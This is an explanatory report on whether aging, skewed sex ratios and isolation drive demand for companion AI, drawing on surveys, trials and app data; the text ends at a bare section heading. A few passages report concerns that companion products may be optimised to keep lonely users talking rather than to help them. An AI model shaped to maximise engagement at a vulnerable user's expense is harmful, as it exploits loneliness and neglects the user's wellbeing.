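# Aging, Sex Ratios, Isolation and the Market for Companion AI

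## What is companion AI, and what would show that demographics drive demand for it?

Companion AI is any artificial intelligence system that people use for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship, whatever its makers built it for. Most of it is text or voice chat running on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Commentators often attribute its popularity to population trends, such as aging societies, more people living alone and, in some countries, especially China, young men outnumbering young women. Many also worry that if lonely people make good customers, developers may earn more by keeping them talking than by helping them.

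That explanation combines claims that need separate evidence. Researchers can use a census to count unmarried men or widows living alone, but not to find out whether these people talk to a chatbot, pay for it, or feel better afterwards.

### The products

A companion app is a product sold mainly for ongoing relationships with AI characters. On Character.AI, for example, users chat with fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors, therapists or characters they create themselves (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Living with AI Companions*, 2026). Replika and the Chinese app Xingye are also companion apps.

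A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or China's Doubao, is a chatbot for many tasks, but some people use one for company. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their AI partners. A language model classified 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. The partner ran on ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. More posts described a relationship that grew unintentionally out of practical use (10.2%) than a deliberate search for a companion (6.5%). One forum's popular posts are not a reliable guide to market share, especially as Replika users have a forum of their own. Still, a count of companion-app customers alone would miss people who use general assistants as companions.

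A companion robot is a physical device meant to keep someone company by talking or responding to them. One example is ElliQ, a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics that starts conversations with older people in their homes without waiting for a command. Another is Hyodol, a South Korean doll for older people.

### Loneliness and social isolation

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have (*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death*, 2025). Social isolation is an objective lack of connections, meaning few contacts or little time with anyone. A widower who sees nobody from Monday to Friday and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely. A student can eat with her flatmates every evening and still be lonely because she feels that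 none of them knows her.

Isolation and loneliness often occur separately. *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support* (Menec, Newall and colleagues, 2020) found that among about 30,000 Canadians aged 45 to 85, 15.6% were isolated only, 6.7% were lonely only, and 3.0% were both. Only about one isolated person in six was also lonely. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs used; the study counted people as lonely if they had felt lonely on at least three days of the past week. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) also found a weak link in a national sample of older Americans. It tested marital status, living arrangements and several other outward signs of isolation one at a time, and none explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness.

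The standard questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its long form has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship", which respondents rate as never (1), rarely (2), sometimes (3) or often (4). Half of the statements describe the opposite of loneliness, such as "There are people I can talk to", and are scored in reverse, so "often" counts as 1 and "never" as 4. Totals range from 20 to 80, with higher totals indicating greater loneliness.

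Twenty items are too many for a telephone survey, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions about how often respondents lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Answers are scored 1 (hardly ever), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), so totals range from 3 to 9. A one-point change is a sixth of the range on the three-item scale and a sixtieth on the 20-item scale.

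Neither form has an agreed score at which a person counts as lonely. Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring loneliness*, gave both forms to 1,742 French midwifery students. On the short form, 45% of the students counted as lonely with a threshold of 6, but only 23% did with a threshold of 7. Someone who answers "some of the time" to all three short-form questions scores 6, and so counts as lonely under the first threshold but not the second. Average scores are therefore safer to compare than percentages of lonely people, unless the percentages use the same threshold.

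### From demography to design

Two terms from demography come up often in this debate. The sex ratio at birth is the number of boys born for every 100 girls, normally about 105. A marriage squeeze is a shortage of potential spouses for one sex, caused by unequal numbers of men and women of marrying age.

Patel and Kostovic (2023) made the whole argument early, in *AI Doomer vs Techno-Optimist*, an essay published that October in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries. They cited a projection that China would have a surplus of 30 million men by 2028, argued that AI girlfriends and boyfriends could fill a vast unmet need for companionship, and said that Character.AI users already spent over two hours a day on the service. They warned that "unchecked optimization pressure" could produce a population of isolated addicts, but preferred the hopeful reading, in which the same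 technology relieves loneliness.

Spelled out, the argument has four links:

1. A demographic change leaves more people with less company than they want.
2. Those people turn to AI for it.
3. Their use brings in revenue.
4. Developers design the product around that revenue.

Each of these can fail. More people living alone need not mean more people wanting company. Menec and colleagues asked participants whether they had wanted more social, recreational or group activities in the past year. Among those who were isolated but not lonely, 49.4% said yes, compared with 47.3% of those who were neither isolated nor lonely, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

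A need for company also doesn't always lead people to use companion AI. A lonely woman of 80 may never have heard of Replika, or may find confiding in a program absurd and ring her sister instead. People can also use companion AI without needing company. The forum members who began a relationship with a chatbot while working on something else had not been looking for company, and 59% of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey already had a romantic partner.

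How much revenue a companion product earns from its use depends on the payment model and the state. Every conversation uses computing power that the developer must pay for, and a user who neither subscribes nor sees advertisements brings in no revenue to cover it. Patel and Kostovic describe a companion product from the Chinese developer MiniMax whose use was soaring until screenshots of AI girlfriends began to circulate and the product went offline, where it could earn nothing regardless of demand.

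A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, but three hours cost the developer more to serve. A developer that relies on such fees has a strong reason to design its product to prevent cancellations. It has a much weaker reason to make each conversation longer, unless longer conversations reduce cancellations.

### Engagement, churn and displacement

Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as minutes spent, messages sent or days active. Engagement optimization means choosing designs or training models to raise those numbers. Design can affect them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used one of three versions of ChatGPT. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with a neutral voice and 6.16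 with a more emotionally expressive voice. These times are short partly because participants were doing an assigned task of at least five minutes a day.

Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period, and retention is the share who stay. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered the second survey, roughly a quarter, had stopped using the service. This is only a rough illustration of churn, because 743 of the original 1,182 participants did not answer the second survey and because a company worries most about losing paying users. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. That could be because engagement reduces churn, or equally because enthusiasts both chat more and stay longer.

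Displacement is time with AI taking the place of time with people. If someone spends an evening with a chatbot instead of watching television alone, that isn't displacement. To show displacement, a researcher has to know how much time people spent with others both before and after they started using the AI, and many studies measure it only once. Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI that causes distress when the AI is unavailable or makes its use hard to limit. A person can talk to a chatbot for hours without being dependent on it, and even someone who uses one briefly can be dependent.

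### What a trial can show that a survey cannot

Suppose a survey finds that people who use companion AI are lonelier than people who do not. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, lonely people may be more likely to choose chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, may have led to both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A survey at one moment cannot separate these possibilities. There is evidence that some people seek out chatbots because they are already struggling. Aalto University researchers interviewed 18 active users, many of whom described turning to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship (*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*).

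Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but it does not prove that one caused the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later on one measure, and feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later on a broader measure of social connection. Both could be true, and something else, such as a bad year, could still explain either result.

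Researchers in a randomized trial assign participants to conditions by chance, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did with 183 people in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. With enough participants, each group has similar proportions of people who are shy, bereaved or recently divorced, and of people who differ in ways nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference.

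This protection covers only what the researchers randomized. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT and the type of conversation, so the voice versions caused the extra minutes people spent with them. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start, but that comparison is no better than a survey's at showing cause, because someone having a miserable month may well talk more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, the cause might just as well be holidays or the season.

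### Reading a coefficient and its interval

Studies in this field usually report their results as standardized coefficients, which express relationships in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. This allows comparison between questionnaires with different scales. Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.43 between how intensively people used chatbots at the first survey and a year later. On this estimate, someone who started one standard deviation above the average would be 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later than an otherwise similar person who started at the average. This is a prediction, and whether it also describes a cause depends on how the researchers got their data.

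A 95% confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary because of chance in sampling. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the 0.43 estimate runs from 0.31 to 0.54, well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the link. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people who first used chatbots mainly for companionship disclosed more about themselves a year later. The coefficient was 0.19, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.46. These data are compatible with a slightly negative relationship, no relationship or a fairly large positive one, so they don't show that there is no relationship. The interval also accounts only for chance in sampling. If lonely people are more likely to become users, a larger sample will give a narrower interval around the same misleading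 estimate.

### Testing the demographic explanation

A trial of a chatbot's effect on loneliness provides evidence about benefit but little evidence about demand, because the researchers recruited the participants and told them to chat. Researchers also cannot test experimentally whether a surplus of men raises demand, because they cannot assign that surplus to some provinces and not others.

The next best test compares places or birth cohorts whose populations diverged long before companion AI existed. Chatbot use in 2026 cannot have changed the sex ratio at birth in 2000, which rules out reverse causation. But provinces with many unmarried men may also be poorer and more rural, so a fair comparison must match them with provinces that have similar incomes and urbanization but more balanced sex ratios. If a marriage squeeze drives demand, men in the hardest-hit cohorts should use companion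 AI more than comparable men elsewhere, and the difference should appear mainly among men without a partner.

Aging drives demand for companion AI only if the users are old, or are at least people whom aging has left with too little company. A rise in companion app use in an aging country is weak evidence of this, because the app users and the older people may be largely different groups. Half of the American Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey were 27 or younger.

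## Who uses AI for companionship, and are they lonelier than other people?

The youth of Character.AI's users could be a quirk of one app, but national surveys of American adults show much the same thing. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, questioned 5,119 adults. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives these shares of each age group:

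| Age | Use any chatbot | Use one for companionship | Use one for emotional support or advice | Use Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 7% | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Pew found that 7% of adults under 30 used a chatbot for companionship, about seven times the 1% among those 65 or over. Much of that gap exists because most older people don't use chatbots at all; only 23% do, compared with 66% of adults under 30. Among chatbot users, about 11% of the younger group and 4% of the older group used one for companionship. The 4% is uncertain because Pew rounds to whole numbers, so the 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. That puts the rate among older chatbot users somewhere between 2% and 7%. They are probably less inclined than young users to seek company from a chatbot, but by much less than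 a factor of seven.

Companionship is also the least common use of AI on Pew's list. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 4% of all adults use AI for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 42% to search for information.

Personal use looks even rarer when measured by messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages involved relationships or personal reflection. This is compatible with Pew's figures, because someone who sends fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a breakup has used the chatbot for emotional advice, even though only about 2% of their messages were personal.

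### Why one survey finds 4% and another 27%

Three months after Pew's survey, Elon University commissioned one that produced a much higher figure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of internet-using American adults as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 people to find 1,000 who qualified.

The age pattern is similar to Pew's but flatter. The share who qualified was 36% among people aged 18 to 29, 38% among those 30 to 49, 17% among those 50 to 64, and 14% among those 65 and over. Men qualified more often than women (30% against 24%). Education made little difference. The share was 24% among people with no education beyond high school, 31% among those with some college, 29% among those with a four-year degree, and 25% among those with a postgraduate degree.

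Most of the disagreement between 4% and 27% comes from the questions. Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for companionship", yes or no. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which ran the survey with the university's polling unit, counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

- amusing or entertaining themselves
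- sharing thoughts and experiences
- getting advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

Under this definition, someone who asks ChatGPT for a limerick is an AI companion user. Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, at 66% of those who qualified, while only 20% had turned to AI when lonely.

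Multiplying each of these shares by 27% turns it into a share of all internet-using adults, which makes the two surveys easier to compare.

| Purpose in the Elon survey | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of internet-using adults | Nearest item in Pew's survey, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% | 25% (fun or entertainment) |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% | 10% (emotional support or advice) |
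| When lonely | 20% | 5% | 4% (companionship) |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% | not asked |

The Pew and Elon surveys give similar figures for the use of AI for company in the ordinary sense. The figures would not be expected to match exactly, because the questions were worded differently, Elon excluded adults who are offline, and only Elon set a six-month limit. But Pew's "fun or entertainment" item alone covers a quarter of American adults, so a definition that includes amusement was bound to produce a figure like 27%.

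Even 4% or 5% may be too low, since people can be reluctant to call themselves "lonely" or describe their AI use as "companionship". In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users, or about 10% of internet-using adults, agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with agree-or-disagree statements. A reasonable range for American adults who at least sometimes use AI for company is 4% to 10%, and the 27% figure mostly reflects other uses.

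Companion users mostly use general assistants. In the six months before the Elon survey, 83% of them used ChatGPT and 8% used Character.AI. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Google's Gemini and 1% Character.AI. Some of this again reflects the broad definition, which includes people who ask a chatbot for things like limericks and have no reason to install a companion app. When Rainie and Husser asked people to describe their relationship with AI, 45% called it just a tool, 38% mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% something like a friend or confidant.

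### How many of the users are old?

Pew's rates measure how common companionship use is within each age group. We can estimate the age makeup of all users by weighting each rate by the size of its group. In rounded census figures, about 20% of adults are aged 18 to 29, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 23% are 65 and over. For every 100 adults, the youngest group therefore contributes 0.20 × 7 = 1.40 companionship users, and the same calculation applies to the other groups.

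| Age | Share of adults | Companionship rate | Users per 100 adults | Share of all companionship users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% | 1.40 | 34% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 6% | 1.98 | 48% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 2% | 0.48 | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 1% | 0.23 | 6% |
| All adults | 100% | | 4.09 | 100% |

The total of 4.09 matches the 4% that Pew reports for all adults, which suggests the weights are about right. People aged 65 and over make up nearly a quarter of American adults but only about 6% of those who use chatbots for companionship. Four in five of those users are under 50.

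The 1% rate among older people is so small that rounding and sampling error matter a lot. If the true rate were 2%, older people would make up 11% of users, the same as their share of companion users in the Elon survey. To make up a quarter of users, they would need a rate of about 6%, similar to the rate among people in their thirties and forties. Even 1% of the roughly 61 million older Americans is about 600,000 people.

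By the same arithmetic, aging alone would lower companionship use. If the share of adults aged 65 and over rose from 23% to 30%, the other groups shrank in proportion, and nobody's habits changed, the share of adults using AI for companionship would fall from 4.1% to 3.8%, because older adults use it least. But habits are changing. Chatbot use of any kind among Americans aged 65 and over rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026 (Pew altered the question slightly in between), and people now in their forties will bring their habits into retirement. Companionship use could therefore rise as the population ages, but the growth would have to come from changed behavior.

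### Teenagers and students

Surveys of the young produce the largest figures of all. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, gives the sample as more than 16,000 and reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. (Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the same study, puts the sample at 15,925.)

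Someone who has used AI as a companion doesn't necessarily have an AI companion, though news coverage treats the two as the same. Many of the young people were also unenthusiastic, and in most countries they were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Among those with AI friends, almost half of the Australians but only 12% of the Poles rated the relationship as high quality.

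A lack of friends can't explain most of this use. About 93% of the young people had a close friend they saw in person. Even if all of the other 7% used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. But a young person who has a friend can still want somebody to confide in. Век reports that only 41% described their in-person friendship as high in support and closeness.

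A survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, also found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

The most quoted figure for American teenagers is even higher. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used AI companions. Most respondents used them less than weekly or not at all. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* puts regular users, those who used companions at least a few times a month, at 52%, including 21% who used them a few times a week and 13% who used them daily.

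Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) describes AI companions as platforms such as CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika "and similar conversational AI systems". A teenager might well count ChatGPT as a similar system. This probably explains much of the gap between the nearly three-quarters of teenagers who had used a companion in 2025 and the 7% of adults under 30 who were using Character.AI the next year, though some of the teenagers may have tried one once and lost interest.

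A count of users is not evidence that AI companions are replacing human relationships, though Common Sense's chief executive, James Steyer, spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" when the organization released the survey (Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*).

A broader survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 followed in March 2026. It found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day (Common Sense Media, 2026). The survey firm reached the children through parents already on its panel, so it missed children whose parents would never join one (SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). The 86% also covers every kind of AI, and schoolwork probably accounts for a lot of the use. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, learning and research were the main uses of chatbots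 in all three countries (Digital Wellness Lab's *See what happens when we amplify youth voices*).

### Counting downloads instead of people

Surveys cover only some countries, so global estimates often rely on app data. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated that people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times worldwide by July 2025. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users that year.

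Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use companion apps. One person can install five apps and delete them all within a day, and each installation counts as a download. The Appfigures estimate covers only Apple's and Google's stores, so it misses most Android users in mainland China, where Google's store does not operate, and people who use Character.AI only in a web browser. Estimates of website traffic include browser users, but they count visits rather than people, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop can look like two people.

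Neither kind of estimate counts people who confide in ChatGPT, which American evidence suggests is more common than using a companion app. The estimates also don't record anyone's age, living arrangements or loneliness. They can show that interest in companion apps is large and international, but they can't help determine whether isolation causes it.

### Who is lonely, and who is alone

If isolation drives demand for companion AI, the people with the least company should be the most likely users. Loneliness and isolation lead to different predictions about which age groups will use it most.

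Loneliness is more common among young people. The WHO's Commission on Social Connection reported in 2025 that about one in six people worldwide is lonely, including 17% to 21% of those aged 13 to 29 and about 12% of those over 60. An earlier Meta and Gallup survey in 142 countries found that 24% of people were lonely, with the highest rate among those aged 19 to 29 (Space Daily's *A survey across 142 countries found that about almost a quarter* (2026)). The two totals differ partly because there is no agreed threshold for loneliness.

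American figures for young people can be higher. Hopelab and Data for Progress surveyed 1,304 people aged 13 to 24, and 35% said loneliness disrupted their daily life. Axios first gave the figure as half in *More than a third of young people say loneliness disrupts daily life* (2025), then corrected it.

The WHO estimates that isolation affects up to one in three older people and one in four adolescents. About 28% of Americans over 65 who live outside institutions live alone, a much larger share than among people in their early twenties. One-person households rose from 13% of all American households in 1960 to 29% in 2023.

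Time spent with friends in person has also fallen, most of all among young people. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, the average American spent about 60 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020. Among people aged 15 to 24, that time fell from roughly 150 minutes to 40. The pandemic lowered the 2020 figures, but the decline had begun well before it.

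Across age groups, the use of AI for companionship rises with loneliness and falls as living alone becomes more common. This gives some support to the idea that feeling lonely matters more than living alone. But loneliness differs much less by age than companionship use does. In the WHO's figures, young adults are about one and a half times as likely to be lonely as people over 60, while in Pew's survey they were about seven times as likely to use a chatbot for companionship. The comparison is rough because the WHO's figures are global and Pew's are American, but loneliness could explain only a small part of such a large gap. Most of it seems to come from familiarity with chatbots.

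Rising isolation also doesn't fit the timing of chatbot adoption well. Living alone has become more common over sixty years, while the share of American adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in about eighteen months. The increase in living alone may have left more people open to an artificial companion, but it can't explain why so many started using chatbots in 2025 and not in 2015. The obvious reason is that good chatbots weren't available in 2015.

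Most lonely people don't use AI for company. Loneliness disrupts the daily lives of 35% of young Americans, while 7% of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship. The age ranges don't quite match, but even if every one of those users were lonely, about four in five lonely young people would not be using chatbots this way. In the Gallup study, six in ten young people often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and Gault reports that those who did so found it almost exactly as helpful as others found spending time with people.

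The WHO's estimate that one in six people are lonely is therefore a poor guide to demand for AI companions. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* nevertheless goes straight from that figure to how AI companions might help fight a loneliness epidemic.

### Do lonely people use it more, or do confident people?

There are two plausible accounts of who uses AI for companionship. One is that people who lack friends, a partner or a sympathetic listener turn to AI to compensate. The other is that people who are comfortable with technology, and perhaps already sociable, use chatbots for many other things and eventually talk to them about their feelings too.

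The clearest evidence for compensation comes from the Elon survey, which asked its companion users how many close relationships they had. Among those with two or fewer, 29% had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 19% of those with three to five and 15% of those with six or more. The gap between the first and last groups is too large to be explained by sampling error. People with few close relationships were also more likely to discuss their feelings with AI (39%, against 30% in both other groups). They were somewhat less likely than people with many to use it for entertainment (63% against 72%), so their extra use was mainly for emotional support, as the compensation account predicts.

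Yet most people who turn to AI when lonely have several close relationships. Only 24% of the Elon survey's companion users had two or fewer. Weighting each group's rate by its size shows that about 65% of those who had used AI when lonely had at least three. People with fewer close relationships were still more likely to use AI this way, which suggests that some use it to compensate.

Elon asked the relationship question only of people who had already qualified as companion users. The results therefore show that, among these users, people with few close ties use AI differently. The isolation argument depends on such people being more likely to start using it, which the results don't show. Zhang and colleagues found a link between small social networks and companionship use, but their sample consisted of people who were already on Character.AI.

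Loneliness has predicted the use of AI for companionship better than network size has, but the evidence is not decisive. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, though the researchers said they couldn't tell which came first. Folk and Dunn's year-long study is more informative because it found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship. That could mean they lack company in person, or only that they are comfortable making friends online.

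The evidence on being single is thinner. Elon's published tables break the answers down by characteristics such as income, region and political party, but not by marital or relationship status. The only relevant figure from a companion app comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that 59% of the Character.AI users they studied had a romantic partner. This doesn't suggest a market made up mainly of single people. Among Elon's companion users, only 11% of men and 6% of women use AI for romantic chat. More of them (29%) had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships, which implies that they have such relationships.

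The sex difference depends on the kind of use. Among the companion users, 23% of men and 17% of women had turned to AI when lonely, but 37% of women and 28% of men had used it to discuss their feelings. A larger share of men than women qualified as companion users. Among all internet users, therefore, about 7% of men and 4% of women use AI when lonely, and about 8% of men and 9% of women use it to discuss their feelings.

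The adoption account also has solid support. In the Elon survey, 66% of people who used chatbots daily counted as companion users, compared with 30% of those who used them a few times a year. Part of this gap arises because daily users have more chances to do one of the seven things that count as companion use. Younger adults are also more confident with chatbots, with 31% of those under 30 telling Pew they were extremely or very confident in using them, compared with 6% of those 65 and over. Among people who don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 29% gave not knowing how, and only 3% gave fear of being judged. But the question was about chatbots in general, and confiding in one may carry more stigma.

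Daily users are also more outgoing. In Elon's sample, 57% of daily AI users said they actively seek out social plans, compared with 43% of those who used it a few times a week or month and 39% of those who used it a few times a year. Age explains at least part of this difference, because people under 45 are more likely both to make social plans and to use AI daily. But daily users were no more likely than the others to have two or fewer close relationships, which is not what one would expect if people used AI heavily mainly because they were isolated.

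Among the same outgoing daily users, 29% had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 16% of the middle group and 11% of the occasional users. People with active social lives can still feel lonely at times. The two accounts may therefore describe different steps. Familiarity with the technology seems to determine who uses a chatbot at all, and missing or unsatisfying relationships then affect what they use it for.

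The differences by income fit this reading. Among Elon's companion users, 52% of those in households earning $100,000 or more had used AI for work or school, compared with 27% of those in households earning under $50,000. The lower-income group was more likely to have used AI when lonely (24% compared with 15%) and to have no more than two close relationships (35% compared with 14%).

People often explain that they talk to a chatbot because it doesn't judge them, a motive that gets little attention in either account. Alison Lee studies belonging at the Rithm Project, which surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a report published in March 2026. Lee told The 74, an education news site, that young people don't feel they have permission to be their "real, unfiltered selves", and so turn to AI that affirms them. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they wouldn't tell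 other people. One wrote of venting to AI about arguments with a boyfriend over how often to have sex, which the user never discussed with friends. That person has a partner and friends, and so would not appear in any census table of people who lack company.

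## Does an aging population create a market for companion AI?

Population aging is much easier to forecast than chatbot use, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 has already turned 40. These are rounded figures from national statistics offices and United Nations projections:

| Country | Aged 65 or over now | Projected for 2050 | Older people who live alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | 37% | 20% |
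| South Korea | 21% | 40% | 22% |
| China | 16% | 31% | 14% (of those 60 or over) |
| United States | 18% | 23% | 28% |

Older people are more likely to live alone in the United States than in the other three countries, although the US population will age the least. Japan is catching up, and its national population institute expects the share living alone to rise from 16% in 2020 to 26% in 2050 among older men, and from 24% to 29% among older women.

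Care workers are already scarce. *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites an OECD count of five long-term care workers per 100 people over 65, on average, across 31 member countries. That ratio has barely changed in over a decade, and maintaining it would require over 60% more workers by 2040. Japan's health ministry expects the country to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Bank of Korea economists put South Korea's shortage at 190,000 in 2022 and at least 610,000 by 2042. Estimates of China's shortage run into the millions. In the United States, the research group PHI projects about nine million openings for care aides over a decade, most of them to replace people who leave.

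A shortage of care workers matters for companion AI chiefly because it gives governments and health insurers a reason to buy devices that might keep older people at home for longer. The shortage is mostly of people to help someone wash, dress and get out of a chair, none of which a chatbot can do.

### If nobody's habits change

At the rates Pew found, aging alone would lower average use of chatbots for companionship, because older people use them this way least. The Census Bureau projects about 82 million Americans aged 65 or over in 2050, or roughly 28% of adults, compared with 23% now. In the table, the younger groups' shares of the adult population fall proportionally.

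| Age | Share of adults now | Share in 2050 | Companionship rate now | Rate in 2050 if people keep their habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 19% | 7% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 28% | 1% | 3.5% |

With today's rates and the 2050 shares, the average is 0.19 × 7 + 0.31 × 6 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.28 × 1 = 3.9%, down from 4.1% now. The number of users would still rise, from about 10.9 million to 11.3 million, because there would be more adults. About 200,000 of the additional users would be over 65.

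The effect would be larger in a country that ages faster, such as South Korea, where the share of adults aged 65 or over will rise from about 24% to about 45% by 2050. If South Koreans used chatbots for company at American rates, average use would fall from about 4% to 3.2% over that period.

The last column of the table shows what happens if people instead keep today's habits as they age. Those who will be 50 to 64 in 2050 are now between 26 and 40, so their rate of use would be about 6%. About two-fifths of the over-65s of 2050 are now in their forties, and most of the others are between 50 and 64, so the rate for the whole group would be about 3.5%. Average use would then rise to 5.5%. The higher rates in these older age groups would add about 1.6 percentage points, eight times what aging takes away.

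That projection could easily be wrong, since Pew's survey can't show whether people in their forties use chatbots for company because of their age or because of when they were born. As they get older, they may lose interest, or they may be widowed or housebound and use chatbots much more. Chatbot use can also change far faster than the population ages. The share of older Americans who use any chatbot rose by 11 points in two years, while older people's share of the population rose by less than one point.

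### Easier products

A product that needs no typing might also raise use among older people. Intuition Robotics built its ElliQ robot for people who are uncomfortable with smartphones and complicated menus. The company's chief strategy officer, Assaf Gad, said that most users can set it up themselves and that the biggest obstacle is often remembering the Wi-Fi password (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*). Ordinary voice assistants are already in many older people's homes. In a 2025 University of Michigan poll, a little over half of Americans aged 50 or over had used AI they could speak or type to, most often a voice assistant such as Alexa.

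There is some evidence from China that older people will talk to a general AI assistant. Chinese news outlets have described retirees who chat by voice with Doubao about their health, their cooking and their days. But these are anecdotes, and most of the country's AI users are young. The China Internet Network Information Center's official count for June 2025 was 515 million users of generative AI, about three-quarters of them under 40. About 130 million were 40 or older, but most of them were probably not looking for company.

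Making chatbots easier to use can attract only some of the people who don't use them. Among American adults who don't use chatbots, twice as many told Pew that a major reason was lack of interest as said it was not knowing how.

### What older people say they want

In polls, older people mostly say they want technology to help them stay safe and independent. Three-quarters of Americans over 50 told AARP, the American organization for older people, in 2024 that they wanted to stay in their own homes as they aged. In the Michigan poll, about four in five voice assistant users said the devices helped them live safely and independently. Priorities look similar in South Korea, where older people want care robots to prevent falls and their caregivers want help moving them (The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026)).

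Companionship from a machine is harder to sell to older adults. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* cites a 2023 study in which most older adults doubted that a robot could provide companionship. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 825 mostly older Americans for *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, published the same year, and 69% did not think an artificial companion would make them feel less lonely.

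People who have lived with a robot are more enthusiastic, according to AARP. Skeptics may be wrong about what they would enjoy, or they may turn the robots down, which leaves mostly willing people among the users. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, had never heard of AI before his ElliQ robot arrived, so a survey taken before then would not have recorded him as a potential customer. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "you feel like a dummy at first", but that it came to seem like having somebody living with him. He also sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

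### Who buys an ElliQ

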